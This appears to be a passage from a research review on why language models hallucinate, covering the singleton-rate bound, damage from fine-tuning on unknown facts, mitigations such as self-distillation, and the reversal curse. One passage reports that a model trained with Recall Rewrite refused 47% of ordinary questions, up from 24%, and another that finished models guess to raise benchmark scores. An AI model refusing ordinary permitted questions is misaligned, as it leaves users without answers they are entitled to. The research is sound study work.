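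Suppose the training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two obscure people have one each. The singleton rate is the number of facts stated exactly once, divided by the total number of statements, so here it is 2/10, or 20%. This is roughly the chance that the next birthday to come up is one the text never gave, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing.

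Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that is missing from its training data. If it guesses a date, it will be wrong about 364 times in 365. It could output "I don't know" instead, but pretraining teaches it to imitate text, and text about a person's birthday usually gives a date.

The proof treats the model as a judge of whether answers are valid. The judge accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when writing answers is at least about twice the judge's error rate on an equal mix of true and false ones. For birthdays missing from the training text, the judge can do no better than chance, so it is wrong about half the time. Twice one half is one, which means that the model gets nearly all of these birthdays wrong. Their share of the questions is roughly the singleton rate, and with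 at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate, sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

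The theorem assumes that the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the other answers, that there is only one way to write it, and that the training data contain no errors. It also assumes that each question comes up as often in use as in training. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the data or several ways of stating a fact would raise the error rate further.

With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the minimum depends on the amount of data:

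| Training examples (N) | Calculation, in percentage points | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 − 0.5 − 90.3 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 20 − 0.5 − 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 | 18% |

With enough data, the minimum hallucination rate is close to the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get almost this low, so the bound is nearly tight. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the bound makes it possible to estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate from simple counts over the training data.

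The facts stated once only indicate how much is missing from the training data, not which facts models get wrong. A model could know both obscure birthdays in the example and still have an error rate of 20%, because its errors would be about people whose birthdays it never read.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) supports the basic relationship with simulations in which hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, reduced the hallucination rate, in some cases by half. This also made the models less well calibrated, so it does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that models can go below the theorem's minimum rate without adding any missing facts.

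Developers can also get around this by training a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues accept this and say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, rarely gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. Kalai and colleagues think many finished models still guess because most benchmarks give no points for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score.

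There are mathematical objections too. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's basic bound guarantees nothing when the training data are large enough, unless one also assumes something about how evenly probability is spread over facts. The 2025 version avoids the problem by assuming that every possible answer is equally likely. That assumption suits birthdays, but many other facts are partly predictable, as the PopQA questions about countries showed.

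The bound also doesn't explain many errors. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear more than once, such as the details of published books and articles, yet models are known for inventing references. BLOOM-176B missed about three quarters of the trivia questions that had around ten relevant documents, and Allen-Zhu and Li's model could not answer questions about people whose biographies it had been trained on 540 times.

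## Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

Developers can fine-tune a model on facts it did not learn in pretraining. Models can learn new facts this way, but they tend to lose some of the facts they already had. Reliability after fine-tuning therefore depends on how well the model recalls both the new facts and the old ones.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on.

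### Known and unknown facts

The researchers first tested what their model, a mid-sized Google base model called PaLM 2-S, already knew. They took questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata, and asked the model each one using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable next token and 16 generated with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

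| Category | Model's answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only random samples ever correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

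The first three categories count as known. A fact labelled unknown may still be stored in the weights, but the label predicts behaviour well. No fine-tuned version of the model answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the scores measure how well the model could still use what it had learned in pretraining, not whether it learned the new facts. In this line of research, a hallucination usually means a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning.

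### Slow learning and late damage

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Stopping training at that point (early stopping) made the unknown examples almost harmless. Deleting them from the training set gave nearly the same accuracy.

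The damage came with longer training, as the model learned the unknown examples too. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear model to the test scores after every pass:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

This equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). For a training set that is half known and half unknown, it gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned them all. The measured accuracies were somewhat higher, at 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 passes, but the drop was also about four points.

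A model also learns more unknown examples the longer it trains, so the regression alone can't separate their effect from the effect of long training. The deletion experiment separates the two by removing the unknown examples, and without them, 50 passes of training did very little harm.

Training on a single category at a time shows which facts the model lost.

| Trained only on | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
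|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model missed almost half of the questions it had always answered correctly before. The best training data were facts the model only sometimes got right, rather than the most familiar ones, probably because they trained it to recall facts that were harder to retrieve.

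The damage also extended to seven relations that were absent from the training set. On these, the same equation had coefficients of +3.2 and −3.0, so learning where a place is located could make the model worse at naming founders.

Early stopping protects the old facts by ending training before the model has learned most of the new ones. It therefore suits a developer who only wants to teach the model how to answer questions, but not one who wants the model to learn the new facts.

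### The loss falls on old facts

Two years later, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, measuring the new and old facts separately. Their training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 unknown facts of four kinds, such as which country a place is in. They kept other HighlyKnown facts out of training to see whether the model would still recall them.

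Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the smallest of the three models, learned the question format within one or two passes over the training data, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then started to learn the new facts, and by the end of training it recalled 95% of them but only 78% of the held-out facts. When the researchers trained the same model on known facts alone, it still recalled 96% of the held-out facts.

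The larger models lost less from having new facts in the training set. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B ended 11 to 12 points lower than when trained on known facts alone, while the small model ended 18 points lower. None of these models is large by current standards, so the loss in a leading model could be quite different.

Performance dropped more on facts that a model only partly knew, with the larger models losing 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown facts. This matters in practice because much of what people ask about is probably in this middle range.

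Facts learned in fine-tuning can therefore be very reliable by the simplest measure, which is recall. But the 95% figure covers only the exact questions used in training and doesn't measure how well the model can reason from the new facts. More surprisingly, long fine-tuning on new facts is a reason to trust the model's older knowledge less, even though that knowledge came from pretraining.

### Three explanations

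Researchers have proposed three explanations for the loss:

- **Learned guessing.** Fine-tuning on an unknown fact rewards the model for giving a confident answer that it has no basis for. It may learn to do this in general and start guessing on other questions.
- **Limited capacity.** The weights can hold only so much, so new facts push out old ones.
- **Interference.** Similar names have similar representations inside the model. Changing the weights for a new name therefore also changes the answers for old names that resemble it.

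The three possible explanations for the damage make different predictions. If the model is learning to guess, fine-tuning on any unknown facts should do damage, whatever names they contain. If capacity is the limit, the damage should depend on the number of new facts. If the cause is interference, the damage should depend on how closely the new names resemble the old ones.

Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented places, assigning each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers like Loc_fcfb46ee. The researchers used the same question for both, "Which country is X located in?", and varied the number of places from a thousand to a million. The model learned all the new facts in every case.

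Fine-tuning on a million name-like places lowered the model's score on its held-out facts by 39 points. Fine-tuning on a million identifiers lowered it by only about 4, and fewer identifiers lowered it even less. A shortage of capacity is therefore unlikely to have caused the 39-point drop, at least at this scale.

The researchers also made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each name with random characters. They measured how close the original model's vectors for each type of name were to its vectors for real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

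| 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage rose steadily with similarity, but the answers made little difference. With a million name-like places, the loss was 38 to 41 points whether the countries given as answers were real, invented or random labels.

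### How interference could work

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with the lookup-table picture used in model editing, in which a weight matrix W maps a subject's key k to an answer. Each possible answer y has its own direction u_y, and the model gives the answer with the highest score, u_yᵀWk.

A training step on a new fact with key k_new and answer a changes the matrix by approximately

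ΔW = η(u_a − ū)k_newᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer direction, weighted by the model's current predictions. For an old subject with key k_old, the score of answer y then changes by

η · u_yᵀ(u_a − ū) · (k_newᵀk_old)

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar. Training on an identifier instead of Bergadena gives the same push towards "Greece", but it raises the score for Milan less because the identifier's key overlaps little with Milan's.

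Learning one new fact rarely changes the model's answer about an old one, but learning thousands can. Under the theory, M new facts typically cause a disturbance of about η√(S/d), where S is M times the average squared overlap and d is the length of the vectors. The model forgets an old fact when the disturbance exceeds the correct answer's lead over the next best one. This would explain why the model forgets partly known facts more often, since their correct answers have a smaller lead to begin with.

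The theory gets the ranking in the table right, but its formula gives the wrong ranking if the measured similarities are used directly. For a million identifiers, a similarity of 0.45 gives an S of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S can't exceed 10,000. The formula therefore predicts much more damage from the identifiers, but the loss was about 4 points with the identifiers and 10 with the names. Perhaps much of the measured similarity comes from something that all inputs share and that causes no confusion between them. The theory is best read as qualitative, which is how Kaplan and colleagues present it.

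The experiment also does not fully rule out that the model learned to guess. Identifiers look so unlike place names that the model could learn to guess only about identifiers and keep answering normally about real places. The model also knew every held-out fact well, and a habit of guessing should show up most on questions it can't answer.

### Evidence for learned guessing

Tests on unfamiliar questions do show such a habit. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, so it learns a single "blind guess" that does reasonably well across all of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess is the mix of answers to the unfamiliar questions in the training set.

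In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across the four options. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's predictions came to half B and half C. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were also evenly spread, the model's predictions on less familiar test questions moved towards an even spread instead.

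This habit can also be useful. When the researchers changed the target answer for unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that response to unfamiliar test questions. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to questions at random, the model still gave that response, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

Fine-tuning can also encourage guessing when the model has seen the facts before but knows them poorly. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) sorted the facts in three question sets by how well a model knew them. Fine-tuning on the better-known half gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on the other half, by 7 points on MMLU, 6 on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions. They found the same effect in a small simulation where the model had seen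 every fact in pretraining. They suggest that training on little-known facts teaches a model to ignore the name in the question and give a typical answer for that kind of question, such as "actor" when asked for someone's occupation.

These experiments used short questions. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used the kind of data that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. They took 3,468 prompts with human-written answers from a public collection and had another AI model split the answers into individual claims and write five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its five questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed.

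The researchers then had the unknown claims removed and the answers rewritten using only the remaining claims. If too little remained, a refusal replaced the answer. They call this method Recall Rewrite, and they tested it by asking the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. The table includes an older method that removes claims the base model assigns a low probability. The numbers of unsupported claims were calculated from the published figures.

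| Fine-tuning data | Refusals, of 500 | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite raised the share of claims that were supported by 20 percentage points, but the model refused half of the requests and made only half as many supported claims. Much of the gain came from refusing to write about obscure people. The model mostly refused requests about people for whom the ordinary model made things up.

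The older method's results are better evidence that fine-tuning a model on claims it doesn't know teaches it to guess. The method cut the model's unsupported claims by about a third, with almost no loss of supported claims and no more refusals, so the improvement can't be due to the model avoiding hard questions.

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims directly, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same.

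| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals, of 500 | Share of biography claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models had seen 302 refusals in training, but only the first refused often. This fits the blind-guess account of Kang and colleagues. When every answer contains only known claims, refusals are the only response that the model sees to questions beyond its knowledge. When some answers contain unknown claims, it also sees that it can answer without knowing. The effect isn't proportional, though. Going from half known to none known made almost no difference. (The answers also differed somewhat in length, which the researchers did not control.)

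Training a model to refuse more often can also make it refuse more ordinary questions, a drawback the biography scores don't show. One test mixed ordinary questions with an equal number about things that don't exist. The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused 79% of the questions about nonexistent things, compared with 51% for the model trained on the original answers. Judging from the published scores, it also refused 47% of the ordinary questions, up from 24%.

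Learned guessing and interference can both occur in the same fine-tuned model, and they seem to cause different errors. Interference can make a model unable to recall facts that it previously recalled reliably, as in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues. Learned guessing affects how a model responds when it lacks the answer, as in the tests by Kang and Becker and their colleagues.

### Where the damage occurs in the model

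Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trace these hallucinations to attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier words. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining, so that it was clear which facts the model knew, and used facts about the other 1,000 as new knowledge in fine-tuning.

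When all the training facts of one type, such as majors, were new to the model, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on real questions from Wikidata. A smaller number of new facts did little harm if the training set also had known facts of the same type, but even a few did serious damage if it had none. The share of new facts in the whole training set can therefore be a poor guide to the risk.

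In the damaged models, less attention went to the person's name in the question. Penalizing changes to the output of the attention layers reduced the damage, which suggests that attention plays a part. The problem may still start elsewhere, because the penalty also limits how far training can change the layers that feed into attention.

Zucchet and colleagues reached a different conclusion using a small model trained on invented biographies. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, and they reproduced the collapse in a simple network without attention. They therefore attribute it to the feed-forward layers, which act as the model's lookup table. Their result also conflicts with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that damage comes late, possibly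 because Zucchet's model had learned only biographies, so every new person closely resembled the old ones.

The two groups may be describing different effects. Dang and colleagues compared models after fine-tuning on questions and answers, while Zucchet and colleagues trained on biographies throughout. It is still unclear how much of the damage is to stored facts and how much to the way the model retrieves them.

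At least some of the loss is temporary. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a model that learned two sets of facts, then trained only on new ones. Recall of one old set collapsed, came back as training continued, and later declined slowly. The model never saw the old facts again, so they must have survived the collapse. The study attributes the collapse to a shift that moved all the old representations together, and the later decline to changes that built up fact by fact. A test at a single point in training could therefore greatly overstate the permanent loss. When only the answers in the new data were changed, the same training caused steady forgetting instead.

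Dang and colleagues also looked at how damage spreads from one task to another. They trained on a reasoning task about new people, then tested rewritten versions of the task about known people. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on the original task, by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with different wording but the same meaning. They conclude that damage spreads mainly between tasks with similar wording.

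This seems at odds with the identifier experiment, where the questions were worded identically and almost no damage occurred. But Dang and colleagues gave all their people an English first name and a Chinese surname, so new and old names were always alike. Perhaps the damage is worst when both the name and the rest of the question resemble something in the new data.

### Reducing the loss

The most effective method that Kaplan and colleagues tested is self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model serves as a reference during training. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. Then they continued training on known and new facts together with the loss

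L = L_task + λτ² · KL(p_copy ‖ p_model)

L_task is the usual loss for predicting the target answer. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far the model's next-token probabilities, q, have moved from the copy's, p, and the method averages it over all tokens. The temperature τ controls how much weight the most likely tokens get, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The researchers used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

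The case of τ = 1, which the researchers also tried, shows how a model can learn a new fact while staying close to a copy that doesn't know it. If the copy gave the new answer a probability of p, the loss for that token is lowest when the model gives it a probability of (1 + p)/2. Even if p is almost zero, the new answer gets about half the probability, which is enough to make it the top answer. The other half stays distributed as it was in the copy. If the copy already knew the answer, so that p is near 1, the answer's probability stays near 1.

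The results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B compare self-distillation with other methods. LoRA is a popular way to fine-tune a model with little compute by training a small set of added weights.

| Method | New facts recalled | Held-out known facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
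| Ordinary fine-tuning without new facts | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the loss on old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well. The model's ranking of likely answers seems to be what has to stay stable. In a test with invented places, applying the self-distillation penalty to only the copy's 76 most likely tokens worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens did nothing.

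Training only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This is useful when a developer wants to change how a model responds without adding to its knowledge. With the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, though, the researchers had to train just one part of the attention layers to get the same protection.

Both methods also did well on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.1% to 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples, a difference of six questions on a test of 229. It was 85.2% after self-distillation and 86.0% after attention-only training.

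A simpler approach is to mix known facts into the training data. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of old material greatly reduces forgetting in continued pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues found that mixing in old material helped their model recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse. Dang and colleagues got better results by putting the known facts at the end of training than by mixing them in throughout, even when the known facts made up only 5% of the data. Known facts of one type also protected facts of other types, so the benefit doesn't come only from repeating particular facts.

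Developers can also keep the unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this with their half-known, half-unknown training set. With early stopping, the model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, whereas the model trained on the original answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. Changing the answers also kept longer training from reducing accuracy on the questions the model answered.

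### Models tuned on scientific text

Some research groups fine-tune general models on scientific papers to make them more useful to scientists. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the models more accurate. In their benchmark, SciFactCheck, a model is prompted to write a paragraph on each of 2,500 topics, from engineering to philosophy, and then to give references. They tested 18 models, including seven scientific models, which they compared with the general models these were based on.

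The scientific models did slightly worse on average than the general ones. When software checked the claims against survey papers, the median score was 0.632 for scientific models and 0.667 for general ones. Four scientific models, based on Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, scored five to seven points below their general versions, while the two based on Tulu 2 scored about the same as theirs. OpenScholar did worse than its base model on this check but better on another that used web searches.

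References were a more consistent weakness. All seven scientific models scored lower than their general versions on giving references that exist.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that scientific models are less confident internally than their general versions but use more assertive language. They measured internal confidence by the probability that a model gives to its own words. This was lower on average for the scientific models, but only the four smaller ones were less confident, while the three larger ones were more confident. The difference in assertiveness was tiny, at 4.87 against 4.84 on a six-point scale.

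The scoring is also uncertain. The survey-paper method agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance would predict, and the web-search method did only somewhat better. The annotators also often disagreed with each other.

The study can't show that unknown facts lowered the scores of these real-world scientific models. The models differ in their training methods and data, and nobody measured which facts in that data were new to them. Poor source material or a change in writing style could also have lowered the scores. The results do show that fine-tuning a model on a subject's literature does not always make its answers about that subject more accurate.

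## The same facts placed in the prompt or trained into the weights

The most direct way to test whether it matters how a model acquired a fact is to give it the same facts by two routes and ask it the same questions. Most of these experiments compare facts in the prompt with facts learned in fine-tuning or continued pretraining. The facts are usually invented or taken from recent news, so that the model's earlier training data can't have contained them.

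### The reversal failure

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a very large difference between placing facts in the prompt and training them into the weights. They invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about them. The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. Each statement appeared in 30 wordings. The training data also included 30 facts in both orders, to show the model that such statements can be reversed.

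| Order of the statement | Trained, asked in the same order | Trained, asked in reverse | In the prompt, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

These results are for the largest GPT-3 model. The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. Smaller versions also reversed at least 97% of the statements in their prompts. After training, however, when the model was given the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, different training settings and a dataset of 40,000 documents made no difference.

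The way models learn from text helps to explain this. For a sentence of the form "A is B", the training loss is roughly

−log p(A) − log p(B | "A is")

When a model is trained on a statement that gives a name and then a description, training reduces the loss by making the description more probable after the name. The loss has no term for producing the name after the description. If we picture the model's memory as a lookup table, the name is the key and the description is the value, and the table can't be searched by value. When the statement is in the prompt, the model can attend to both parts of it, so their order hardly matters.

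The prompt test was easier in one respect, because each prompt contained the one relevant statement and three worked examples of the task, while the fine-tuned model had to retrieve the right fact from among 90.

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the problem in facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. Web text probably mentions Tom Cruise's mother far more often in sentences about him than in sentences that start with her, so the training data may not cover both directions equally.

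### The whole training set in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fairer comparison using Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the whole set in its prompt, and gave it the same test both ways. For the largest sets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse with very long prompts. They took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

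On the celebrity data from Berglund and colleagues, the model reversed almost every statement correctly when the statements were in the prompt, and almost none after fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing, which would have scored 25% because each question had four possible names. Fine-tuning had biased it toward names that came at the end of training sentences, whatever the description, and those names were always wrong in this test.

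The researchers then built a larger body of knowledge from invented words. They started with a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, along with their properties, and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word of four or five letters. "Dogs are mammals" might become "gruds are abmes". This kept the structure of real knowledge but made it impossible for the model to answer from pretraining. They wrote up the facts as 2,200 short articles and tested four things:

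- **Rewordings** ask for a fact from the articles in different words but in the same direction.
- **Reversals** turn "gruds are a type of abmes" into "abmes include gruds".
- **Syllogisms** combine two facts. If gruds are abmes and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), then gruds are rony.
- **Held-out categories** appear in the articles only once, with their parent category. The model has to infer everything else about them.

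The wrong options were true of something else in the dataset, so the model couldn't succeed just by picking a familiar phrase.

Putting the facts in the prompt gave better results overall than training them into the weights, but the advantage was much smaller than on the celebrity data. It was clearest for reversals and syllogisms, smaller for rewordings, and minimal for held-out categories, which were hard with either method.

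Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals here. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the facts were related to each other. If the model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can connect eagles to birds without reversing the original statement. The celebrity facts were isolated, so the model couldn't connect them indirectly. Most real knowledge is interconnected, so the celebrity experiment may exaggerate how often fine-tuned facts fail in practice.

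Model size matters too. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, putting the facts in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Nonsense words also seem to make long prompts harder to use. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model's accuracy from the prompt fell considerably, so the prompt's advantage might be larger with ordinary words. All these results come from one family of models, which Google has since replaced several times.

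### Training on inferences drawn in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues also used the prompt to improve the training data. They had a model rewrite each sentence in several ways, including in reverse. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it produced "zax are shorter than trillips". They then put the whole training set in the prompt and asked the model to work out what followed from each document. Finally, they fine-tuned on the original documents and these inferences.

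Fine-tuning with the added text matched putting the facts in the prompt on the celebrity reversals and beat it on many of the other tests. The added text contained no information from outside the training set, so the original documents already held everything the model needed, but plain fine-tuning had not made it usable.

The added text may give away the answers. If a training set contains the reversed fact "zax are shorter than trillips", a question about it only tests recall. To check this, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two bodies of invented knowledge, with added inferences for only one of them. On the other, the model did no better than after plain fine-tuning, so it had learned more facts but hadn't learned to reverse or combine facts in general.

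Training the model to reason before it answered worked better. The training rewarded correct answers to questions about one body of knowledge, and the model also improved on questions about the other. On syllogisms, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. Reasoning helps here because the model can write down one remembered fact, then another, and combine them as if both had been in the prompt.

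Reversals with no detour remained much harder. The reasoning model still recalled facts only in the direction it had learned them, but it could generate a name, recall that person's description and check whether it matched the question. This raised its accuracy well above chance, but it often made mistakes when checking, and its accuracy stayed far below what it achieved when the facts were in the prompt.

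### One fact or two

Changing the training objective can also repair reversals. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied a method that hides parts of each statement and trains the model to fill them in. An ordinary next-word model sees the statement with the name hidden and then has to predict the full statement, so it must work out the name from the description. The paper compared this method with BERT-style training, an older method in which the model reads the text on both sides of a gap.

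The table shows how often models could reverse facts that they had otherwise seen in only one direction.

| Test set | BERT-style model | Next-word model with hidden parts | Either, if the name is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that hiding text was not enough. The model had to be trained to produce the name itself, which is the answer to a reversed question.

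The researchers then examined the repaired models' internal activity to see whether they stored one fact that worked in both directions. If so, a fact and its reverse should look more alike inside the model than two unrelated facts do, but they remained far apart. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to look for a consistent step from each fact to its reverse. In the next-word model, it couldn't distinguish the step to a fact's own reverse from the step to an unrelated fact.

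This suggests that the repaired models stored two separate facts, although the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the two could still be linked in a nonlinear way. Coda-Forno and colleagues didn't test Lampinen's method of adding inferences, but the same explanation probably applies, because that method puts reversed statements directly into the training data and didn't help with facts whose reversals weren't added.

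A correct answer in one direction is weak evidence that the model will answer correctly in the other. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a staff directory and checks that it gives each person's job correctly can't assume that it will name the right person when asked who does that job.

### The same training with different results

A model can also fail when a question keeps the direction of the training text and changes only the format. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) showed that whether the model succeeds in this case depends on what it had learned before it saw the fact.

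They worked mainly with Pythia-410M, a small open model, and used made-up countries and capitals. One copy first learned 1,000 facts as plain statements, while another learned the same facts in five formats, including questions and dialogue. They then trained both copies in the same way on 1,000 new facts, all written as "The capital of X is Y". The table shows how often each copy correctly completed prompts about the new facts.

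| Prompt | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five formats |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learned the new facts equally well, and neither had seen the last four prompts in training. The first copy still gave no correct answers to the "- Capital of X:" prompt after four times as much training on the new facts.

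The earlier facts didn't have to be relevant, or even true. After earlier training on currencies, the model answered 90% of the "- Capital of X:" prompts correctly. After earlier training that paired each country with another country's capital, it still got 64% right. It had evidently learned to look up a fact when a prompt ended in a certain way, and could apply this to facts it learned later.

Jang and colleagues confirmed that the first copy had stored the answers. They recorded its internal activity just before it answered "The capital of X is" and replaced the activity at the same point in the "- Capital of X:" prompt with this recording. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96%.

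In this experiment, accuracy on one prompt ranged from 0% to 98% even though the route, the facts and the number of exposures were the same. Knowing that a model learned a fact in fine-tuning would not have helped predict its accuracy on that prompt. The main pattern also appeared in other small models from the Qwen and Llama families. Commercial models have seen questions in many formats, so they are unlikely to fail this completely, but the partial failures in the last two rows could be more common.

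### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

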